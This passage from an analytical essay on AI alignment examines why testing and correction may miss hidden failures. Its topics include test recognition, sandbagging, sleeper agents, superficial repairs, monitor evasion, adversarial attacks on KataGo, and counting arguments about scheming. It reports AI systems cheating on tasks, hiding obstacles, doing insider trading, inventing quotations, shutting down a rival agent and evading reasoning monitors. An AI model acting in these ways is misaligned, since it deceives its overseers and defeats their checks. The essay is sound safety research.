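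Designers also have some control over what spreads. Betley's educational examples suggest that what a model learns from a behaviour can depend on the request it answers. Wichers and colleagues used this idea in a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts tell the model to misbehave. Because the model is then following instructions when it cheats, training is less likely to make it cheat in general. Wichers and colleagues found that models trained this way were less likely to misbehave once the instruction was removed. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a similar method to reduce the misalignment that came from reward hacking. However, the method only works if a company knows which behaviour its training might reinforce by mistake, and OpenAI would not have known to write a prompt about goblins.

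## Failures that survive testing and correction

A company can correct only behaviour that somebody has noticed, and many unintended behaviours are harder to notice than a goblin. A hidden failure is an unintended behaviour that a model already has when it passes its tests. The folder assistant had a hidden failure when it went on sale. Its weights already contained the rule about older files, although no signed contract had disappeared yet.

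Hidden failures have three main sources, the simplest of which is rarity. A situation that comes up once in a million uses will probably not appear among 10,000 test cases, so testers won't see how the model handles it.

Other failures involve properties that no test measures, so they can happen in front of testers without lowering any score, as flattery did before OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update. Anthropic's advice to developers, reported in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, uses conversations about suicide as an example. If a test counts only refusals, a model that refuses every question gets full marks, even though it never supports anyone in a crisis or directs them to human help. Single-message tests have a similar weakness, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

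A model may behave differently when it appears to be under test, even without any plan to deceive. Graded exercises tend to look alike, so a model can learn one habit for situations that resemble them and another for the rest, much as a child may spell more carefully in a dictation than in a letter.

Running more tests of the same kind helps find rare failures, but it doesn't help find failures in properties the tests don't measure, and it helps little if the model can recognise the tests.

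### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask for the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, which they call the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a product used a billion times would fail 300,000 times. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need 3 million tests without a failure.

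The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. If a fault appears in one case in a thousand, the chance that ten thousand tests all miss it is only about 1 in 22,000. Premise 2, that the people who choose among models notice departures from intended behaviour, is therefore well supported for faults that are fairly common and easy to recognise.

But the calculation makes two assumptions that real tests often break. One is that the tests are independent. If an engineer produced the 10,000 cases by rewording 100 prompts, and the model treats every version of a prompt alike, the company has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

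The other assumption is that the tests come from the same distribution as the product's real use. Suppose that 1% of what customers do is unlike anything in the tests. A clean record puts no limit on the failure rate in that 1%, so the bound for the product as a whole is about

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0003 ≈ 1.03%

This would allow more than 10 million failures in a billion uses, and no number of further tests of the old kind could bring the bound below 1%. The model almost certainly won't fail in every unfamiliar situation. But expecting it to do well in them depends on premise 4, that selection produces a disposition that also holds in untested situations, and the clean record is not enough to establish that premise.

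OpenAI makes a similar concession in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model. Six days after publishing the report, the company expanded the discussion of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider the failures that remain and the limits of its monitoring.

### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

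In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could affect the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

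After being trained again, the attacker found a completely different weakness. It led KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, and researchers measure this search in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the new attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo only a little. The attacker won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at 10 million, a search that takes more than an hour per move on expensive home equipment.

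The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. It wins only by exploiting a flaw in its opponent, and people can exploit the same flaw. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, even winning after giving it a nine-stone head start. Two other superhuman programs also have the flaw. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

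### Why ordinary play had not exposed the flaw

Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

KataGo's training was unlikely to reveal the ring problem because it played against itself. If both sides misjudge ring-shaped groups in the same way, training doesn't favour steering the game towards one, and neither side exploits the other's mistake. Human opponents were also unlikely to reveal the problem, because they were trying to play good Go and the attacker's moves are poor against anyone without the flaw.

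KataGo's developer gave a more detailed explanation in a comment on the blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network had probably learned a simple rule for judging a group's safety by passing information about empty points from one stone to the next. This rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would have done little to push the network towards a more complicated rule that was always right. The developer was more than 70% confident in the general idea. Such a rule might fail on a ring-shaped group, since a count that goes all the way round could include the same empty points twice.

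The flaw was a shortcut that almost never hurt KataGo in ordinary play. KataGo could have failed in well under one in a thousand normal games, yet it failed in 97% of games against an opponent that looked for the flaw. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence of how often a system will fail once somebody has a reason to search for failures.

It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial AI. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and most customers are not trying to make a product fail. But the researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be a hard target. It was superhuman by a wide margin and had been trained to compete against an opponent.

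### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the training games from positions that contained rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo had only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired version, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different ring.

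Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair, after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training. They also tried two repairs of their own. In the first, they repeated a cycle nine times, training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the updated KataGo. In the second, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer suspected that this contributed to the problem.

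| Repaired program | New attack | Visits per move for the program | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence and attack | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence and attack | Ring, from an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
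| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the trick without a ring, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and the rules then forbade the recapture it needed. In February 2024, its developer added examples of this trick and of the latest ring attack to the training games, but the ring attack on the May version still won more than half its games.

Each of the two defences based on extra training worked well against the attacks it had trained on. The version that went through nine rounds beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but its defence did not generalise to slightly different rings. People find these differences subtle and can stop one version of the attack about as easily as another. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional network can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because playing only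 against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore.

The repairs generally made new attacks harder to find, and the separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. The researchers therefore suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, and that training against more varied opponents might also help.

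Whether such a collection is affordable depends on how much each repair covers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works this out for a simplified case with N possible attacks, in which a defender finds attacks at random and repairs each one. When k attacks are left, each search has a k/N chance of finding one, so the next discovery takes N/k searches on average. If each repair stops only the attack that prompted it, finding them all takes

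N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

searches. For 1,000 attacks this comes to about 7,500, and the last 100 attacks account for nearly 5,200 of them. Now suppose that the attacks belong to ten equal families and that each repair stops a whole family. The same reasoning gives an average of only 29 searches. For a person who understands rings, all the ring attacks on KataGo belong to one family. For the repaired networks they evidently belonged to many.

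### Models that recognise tests

Current models can often tell testing from real use. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently recognised that it was being tested, and that it told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about this. Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to the trade publication Forkast.

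Newer models have not reversed the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is the company's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing it was being tested. In some tests, the model also failed more often to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

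Even these figures may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic itself warns that its models may be aware of tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and admits that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect. Anthropic also raises the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

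A model may remark that a task looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway, so recognising a test is not in itself misbehaviour. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. For example, a tester who gave Anthropic's Hacker Opus only graded tasks would have overestimated how often customers would see it cheat.

Good test results are weaker evidence when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. If such a model recognises every test, it will pass 10,000 tests just as a sound model would. The results therefore give the company no reason to change its 1% estimate.

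Even rare mistakes in recognising tests could expose a model that behaves well only when tested. If it mistook one test in a thousand for real use, and misbehaved each time, it would misbehave about ten times in 10,000 tests. This is a good reason to make tests more realistic. But if the model also behaves well whenever it is unsure, a test would expose it only if the model was confident that the test was real use.

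Training can also fail to remove behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately planted such behaviours in models and found that the behaviours could survive standard safety training. In some cases, training against the bad behaviour taught a model to conceal it better. In a February 2026 report quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic still expected narrow behaviours of this kind, such as those planted by tampering with training data, to be "especially difficult to catch".

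These results show that safety training does not automatically remove a conditional behaviour once a model has acquired it. They do not show that ordinary commercial training produces such behaviours, so Svarc's objection to purpose-built examples applies here too.

### Removing a fault or only its visible form

Premise 5 relies on developers correcting failures while the consequences are still small. Correction may remove the cause of a failure, or it may leave the cause in place and only teach the model to avoid failing in the situations that developers check.

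Hidden faults can accumulate over repeated rounds of testing and repair. In an invented example, a model starts with 800 faults, all detectable by the company's tests. Each round of testing finds half of the detectable faults that remain. Nine in ten repairs remove the fault, and the tenth only stops it from appearing in tests.

| Rounds of correction | Faults that tests can detect | Faults hidden from tests | Total |
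|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 440 |
| 2 | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| 4 | 50 | 75 | 125 |

In this example, correction leaves the model with 84% fewer faults. But the tests show a fall of 94%, and they can't detect most of the faults that remain. This can happen without anyone intending it, because repeated correction is a form of selection that removes whatever the people doing the correcting can see.

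Nobody knows what share of repairs in real products are of the second kind. A repair can be genuine. Outside researchers tested the updated version of Epic's sepsis model on new patients and confirmed that it had improved. The correction of the goblins in GPT-5.5 came late but involved no concealment.

A more recent repair is harder to assess. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A fall that large is clearly a real change in behaviour, but a superficial repair would look most successful on a test based on a known incident. A clean result also does not rule out rare failures, since even 100 independent runs without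 one would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

Tests that played no part in the repair can help settle such questions. The revised system card for GPT-6 Astra explains which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, and how the test based on the Hugging Face incident relates to training. Tests from outside the company help more. The later GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's scenarios, which suggests that OpenAI's improvements extend well beyond one incident. That result does not address the worry that models recognise tests, because Gray Swan's scenarios are tests too.

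### Does detection improve as well?

In reply to this worry, Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that advances in AI "improve the detection of deception" as well as enabling it. Developers also have advantages that the model lacks. They can examine the inside of the network and add further protections outside it, so a model that fools one check may still fail another.

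Better detection would let the company in the invented example fix most of its hidden faults. Suppose that after the fourth round it gets a new method that exposes 60 of the 75 hidden faults. If nine repairs in ten again succeed, 54 of these faults disappear and 21 hidden faults remain. The company would also learn that one repair in ten had been superficial, which might lead it to change how it makes repairs.

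This reply works only while detection keeps ahead of concealment, and recent evidence on that is mixed. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Forkast reports that monitors that looked only at actions worked better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-6 Astra's internal reasoning was harder to follow. Whether a company's detection improved would therefore have depended on whether it monitored reasoning or actions.

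Watching actions is useful mainly where a bad action does little harm before someone can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual adoption to make that the normal case. But small tasks come from a different distribution from large ones, and good behaviour on them is weak evidence of good behaviour on large tasks if a model's behaviour depends on how closely people seem to be watching, or on a situation that small tasks never contain. KataGo, for example, had proved itself in a great many games of Go before anyone exposed its weakness in handling circular groups of stones.

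Premise 5 therefore holds for failures that appear early and in much the same form as they would take later. Gradual adoption protects a company from other failures only if the company keeps looking for failures in new ways after its old tests stop finding any.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to argue that a company's models have no dangerous hidden failures. It deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It rates the risk from misalignment, meaning behaviour contrary to human intentions, as "low". Anthropic had rated it "very low" in February, as ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* explains. In one controlled experiment that contributed to the change, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

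The report separates pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour broadly, from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, its examination of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. For severe misalignment that depends on context, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

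METR published an assessment of this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

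Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

Their reason for agreeing matters more for premise 5 than the agreement itself. If Anthropic's tests had given strong grounds to believe the models had good dispositions, some of that confidence might carry over to their successors. Confidence based on the models' limited ability does not carry over, because companies compete to remove those limits. METR examined the limits more closely in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), with access to a private version of the report and extensive other data from Anthropic. METR again judged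 the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development.

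## Whether good intentions generalise as reliably as abilities

METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, so the outlook for more capable models depends on whether good intentions carry over to new situations about as well as abilities do.

Abilities generalise widely. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) points out that language models that learned to follow instructions from English examples can also follow them in other languages. This is also mildly encouraging about intentions, because to obey a request in German, a model must both understand German and treat the request as something to act on.

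Here, a model has good intentions if it tries to do what its designers would endorse, whether or not it succeeds. "Tries" is a prediction about its behaviour, not a claim about its feelings. If good intentions generalise as well as abilities, premise 4, that selection produces a disposition that holds in untested situations, should be more likely to be true with each generation of models. If abilities generalise further, better models will be competent in more situations where they pursue the wrong goal, as the folder assistant was at the law firm. Soares gave an early version of this worry in *A central AI alignment problem*.

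### Why the two might come apart

Some people expect good intentions to generalise less reliably than abilities because engineers rarely know exactly what their training rewards. Labels contain mistakes, programs have bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered. Models tend to become capable despite these errors, because ability helps lower almost any loss, and even cheating takes skill if the checker is good. If an engineer meant to train a model on weather records but loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model would be worse at weather than planned, but it would still learn a lot.

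Good intentions lower a model's training loss only where graders reward them. If graders slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a sincere model scores a little worse than one that aims to agree. A model with something like a human conscience might also stop, after millions of calculus problems, to consider whether the work was worthwhile, and so score worse than a model whose only goal was to solve them. On this view, the behaviour that scores best often differs slightly from the behaviour designers would endorse.

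The other part of the case is that a model can correct its own mistakes after training, without a supervisor noticing them. Suppose a model has wrongly learned from its training data that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. While helping to design a suspension bridge, it needs the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9, but writes 2.9. A later figure is then inconsistent with an earlier one, or the simulated bridge behaves absurdly in a storm. The model looks for the mistake, finds the logarithm and recalculates it, this time without assuming that the answer begins with 2.

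Suppose developers tried to teach a model to be kind, but their raters also gave high marks to answers that kept users coming back for reassurance. The model learns to value both seeming kind and making people depend on it. When it later notices the second value, it has no failed calculation or loss of users to suggest a fault. It has to judge that value by its own values, which include the one in question. It might reject the value, but it might equally reject its kindness or blend the two in a way its developers did not foresee.

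If a model has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each of 20 steps, it completes the whole task correctly about 36% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes, that rises to about 90%. Such repairs help with almost any goal, because false beliefs make goals harder to achieve. But a model with a wrong goal doesn't have the same reason to correct it, because the goal being wrong doesn't make it harder to achieve.

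This contrast is persuasive, but it overstates how self-correcting abilities are. Feedback corrects a false belief only when the belief causes a failure that the model can detect. KataGo misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones through years of play because the mistake had almost no consequences in those games. So the difference is one of degree, though probably large for a model that uses tools and can check its results.

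In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith describes another difference between abilities and good intentions, which is how developers can test them. A company can let a model fail at a useful task, change something and try again, but it cannot safely give a very powerful model a real chance to seize control to see whether the model takes it.

### Models already know a lot about what people want

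An optimist can answer that once a model has learned to predict human writing, it must already represent much of what people mean and value. Later training would then only have to connect the model's behaviour to that knowledge, rather than create good intentions from scratch.

How reliably good intentions generalise depends partly on whether a model understands what its designers want before it has a settled goal. Suppose it roughly does, and training makes that understanding its goal. The model then loses reward where the understanding is wrong, so training improves both the understanding and the goal. But if the model already has a different goal, it can use its growing understanding of the designers to do what they want, and training may then improve the understanding without changing the goal. The first order is safer, and it is favoured because pretraining comes before most training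 in goal-directed work.

That is a good reason to doubt that models start with arbitrary goals, but it doesn't show which of their existing concepts will end up guiding them. One of those concepts is what a grader will reward, and its influence on o3 grew during reinforcement learning without safety training.

Another answer to the claim that nothing outside a model corrects its values is that a model that wants to do what its designers intended can check itself against them. It can ask them or read the Model Spec. If it wants to make users dependent and sees that the Spec discourages this, it can treat that wish as a mistake, much as it treated the wrong digit in the logarithm.

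In principle this works. Developers would only have to get this one desire right, rather than every value, provided it was strong enough to override the others. But they would have to instil it by ordinary training, and the model might learn the slightly different desire for its designers' approval. It would then correct itself towards whatever won approval. In its experiment with beneficial traits, OpenAI rewarded openness to correction, among other traits, and the benefits of that training spread widely, so there is some reason to hope that developers can instil the intended desire.

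### How close is close enough?

The values an AI learns may not need to be exactly right. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different conclusions after two equally careful periods of reflection. "Human values" therefore covers a range, and an AI whose values fell within it might be no worse than another person. Incentives also keep most people with bad intentions from doing much harm, so a society can tolerate a wider range of values.

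Grace thinks training could put an AI within this range. Neural networks learn what faces look like from examples, and the faces they generate almost never lack a nose, though a child drawing from memory might well leave it out. Someone listing human values might likewise forget boredom, but a network that learned from many examples probably would not. More data should bring the learned values even closer to human ones. Grace makes an exception for a model that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values it was trained on, since its real values could be almost anything.

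Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that one sort of small error is harmless. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and U′(s) the value that the AI gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI chooses a, its favourite outcome, when b would really have been best, then

U(a) ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the AI prefers a to b. So its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one available.

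The errors that worry Jenner and Treutlein are tiny on average but very large in a few cases. Suppose there are 10,000 possible outcomes, with true values between 0 and 1, and the AI values 9,999 of them correctly. In the last one, the AI has tampered with its supervisors' sensors so that everything looks perfect. This outcome's true value is 0, but the AI rates it at 1.1. The AI's average error is only 0.00011, yet if it considers every outcome, it will choose the worst one. More data helps only if it includes such cases, labelled by someone who knows about the tampering.

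They make the same point about faces. A network that generates typical faces is imitating examples. If you instead search for the image that a face detector scores highest, you get something that isn't a face. An AI that has to do better than any human example is more like that search than like the network imitating examples.

Much then depends on how hard a commercial system searches for ways to reach its goal. Grace describes systems that tend to bring about a result without looking for every route to it, such as a household robot that runs on a huge collection of reflexes. Buyers may prefer these, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Jenner and Treutlein accept this for jobs like driving a car. But an AI has to find a new route to a goal that nobody yet knows how to reach, and competition creates such goals.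 For example, once one political party has a powerful system for placing advertisements, the other needs one that can beat it.

Companies could sell products that fit either description. Tidying folders requires little inventiveness, so a folder assistant has few chances to find a disastrous outcome that its values rate too highly. An agent that a company buys to outcompete its rivals has many more chances, because that work requires more inventiveness.

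A model's motives could also be quite unlike a person's and still be good enough. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith compares them to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough to use even though specially altered pictures that would fool no human can cause them to make mistakes. If today's good behaviour comes from a mix of strange drives, a similar mix might produce equally good behaviour in a stronger model. That is plausible as long as nobody, including the model itself, is searching for cases where those drives lead to bad behaviour, as the altered pictures lead classifiers to make mistakes.

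### What models have done so far

The most direct evidence for optimism is that commercial models mostly behave well. In late 2025, some alignment researchers argued that this was already enough to expect that, with continued care, later models would share their developers' intentions. Reinforcement learning had become much more intense, yet models seemed to get better at doing what developers wanted. The models' written reasoning was mostly honest and never showed them planning to take over the world.

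These optimists also reinterpret some well-known failures. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a trading agent built on ChatGPT received a merger tip from one colleague, along with a warning about insider trading. Another colleague told the agent that everyone was counting on it, and it bought the shares. The agent almost never made such trades when the system prompt strongly discouraged them, and nearly always did when the prompt encouraged them. The optimists think the agent had guessed that its managers wanted an illegal trade they could later deny having ordered.

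They may be right about the agent's guess, but the designers of ChatGPT would presumably not have endorsed insider trading on a manager's hint. If the agent behaves properly only after someone has foreseen the situation and written an instruction about it, its good behaviour has not generalised very far.

Clear instructions do not always prevent cheating either. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4.5 hacked impossible tasks 35% of the time, even when the prompt asked it to say if a task was infeasible. In Gray Swan's test of cheating, later models' rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%, so anyone claiming that models behave well needs to specify which models.

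It can be hard to tell whether a failure is one of ability or of intention. One user asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned article that it apparently couldn't read, and it invented some that were just what the user had hoped for. When somebody else tried the same file, a free version replied that it couldn't read it, while a paid version gave short, genuine quotations from elsewhere without mentioning the problem. If the invented quotations came from confusion, they should become rarer as models improve. But if the model invented them because training had rewarded convincing quotations, a more capable model might invent more convincing ones.

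People similarly dispute what the absence of plots to gain power in models' reasoning shows. A model may not consider gaining power until it plans well enough to see that power would be useful, just as a chess program does not steer towards favourable endgames until it is good enough to recognise them. Optimists answer that models have already read about the idea and write out their reasoning at length, so they would surely have mentioned power if they cared about it. This answer is weaker now that GPT-6.2 Astra has proved better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

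### Counting the goals that fit

A more abstract argument for pessimism is that many goals fit any set of training data, and few of them are the intended one. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies this to scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well. Carlsmith concludes that some version of this counting argument underlies much of the case for expecting schemers.

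Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to answer them all while getting the 992 training problems right has about 430 million digits. Picking one of these ways at random would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right. Real networks do far better because training does not pick at random.

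Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but did little better than a coin toss on new ones. Their weights were usually quite close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5% of new examples right. Ordinary training therefore found a good solution even though bad ones were nearby. Belrose and Pope also argue that treating possibilities as equally likely is a poor guide in general, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

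Their parody refutes any argument that gives every possible pattern of behaviour the same weight. Evan Hubinger and others replied that one should count programs instead. Suppose a string of n bits specifies a program, and the rule for addition uses only the first k bits. The other bits can be anything, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different strings give that rule. A rule that needs 100 bits is then given by 2⁹⁰⁰ times as many strings as a memorised table that needs 1,000. This way of counting predicts that networks will generalise, because the simplest rules are given by the most strings.

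It is much less clear whether counting possible goals also predicts scheming. Steven Byrnes argued in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that it does, for a model that is already very capable. Such a model could score well with almost any goal by working out what its trainers want and supplying it. If specifying a goal takes 20 bits, there are about a million possible goals, and perhaps only one is what the designers intended. But if scheming needed 30 bits of extra machinery, the intended goal would still be favoured by about a thousand to one. Byrnes thinks a very capable model would have most of this machinery anyway, for planning. He accepts, though, that deception takes more computation than honesty, and that we can learn almost nothing from counting about systems that can't scheme.

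I made up those bit counts, and nobody knows the real ones.

The number of possible wrong answers matters little once evidence makes some answers far more probable than others. One commenter illustrated this with a biased coin. If it lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that its probability of landing heads is between about 0.57 and 0.63. Similarly, after researchers moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, many odd rules would still have fitted those levels, but the agents mostly learned to go for the coin.

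*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point, that "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made. Its example is an old puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand about an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the line's two ends are chosen at random, 1/2 if the line is drawn at a right angle to a radius through a random point on it, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle.

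One reader objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any process that nobody had designed to favour them. The essay's author replied that how often a trait appears depends on how strongly the process selects for it. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument that doesn't need an exact count. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a particular reason to think training avoids them. Belrose and Pope consider this version no better, since people once made the same argument about overfitting. The failure of that earlier prediction suggests that training favours something, perhaps simplicity. But we remain uncertain about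 models' motives, because we don't know whether good intentions are simple in the relevant way.

Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning would not be economically useful unless it were strongly biased towards generalising as people want. Critics answer that when a network generalises badly, developers work out what was missing from the data, add it and train again. The usefulness of the products is therefore evidence of how well models generalise after both training and correction, and only on matters that somebody checked.

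### The comparison with evolution

Human evolution seems to be a case where abilities generalised more reliably than goals. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children, but people then invented contraception. People try to correct inherited abilities that no longer serve them, for instance by calming themselves when adrenaline interferes with an exam, but few try to correct their desires so as to leave more descendants.

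In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that developers control training far more directly than evolution controlled human learning. Barnett and colleagues make the same objection and add that Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution more as an extended metaphor than as a testable theory. Both points weaken the comparison with evolution as a forecast, but it is still an example of how a process can successfully select for behaviour in one environment and produce something else in another.

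Belrose and Pope draw a more optimistic lesson from frogs. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots will eat equally well where most black dots are flies. Belrose and Pope see no need to ask whether a frog is "really" aiming at flies or dots, as long as it behaves correctly in the situations it is likely to meet. This is reasonable until those situations change. South Korea's fertility rate has fallen to 0.78 children per woman, although the desires that once kept it high have presumably changed very little. A company that keeps finding new uses for its models changes the situations those models meet much faster.

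### Observations that would favour each side

Researchers could measure the difference directly by separating what a model can do from what it chooses to do. For each unfamiliar task, they would first tell the model exactly what its designers want and see whether it can do it. They would then give another copy the task without that explanation. The figure of interest is

share of tasks done as intended, among those the model is able to do

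One useful measure is the share of the tasks a model is able to do that it does as intended. If a model is able to do 90 tasks out of 100 and does 81 of them as intended, the share is 90%. Optimists should expect this share to stay roughly level as the tasks become less like the training data. If it falls while the model's ability does not, abilities generalise further than intentions. Comparing models of different strength would also help. The UK AI Security Institute found no relation between cheating and capability, which is slight evidence against the view that good intentions improve along with abilities, though the models it compared also differed in their training.

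The claim about self-correction needs a different experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model to make a consistent mistake with logarithms and another to have a mild preference for making users dependent. Both copies would then do months of ordinary work, with tools, a copy of the developer's rules and time to review their own conduct. At the end, each would write training examples for its successor. Pessimists should expect the first fault to fade and the second to persist or change into something else. If both faded, and the successors were free of them, the model's goal of doing what its designers intended would be correcting both kinds of fault, as optimists hope.

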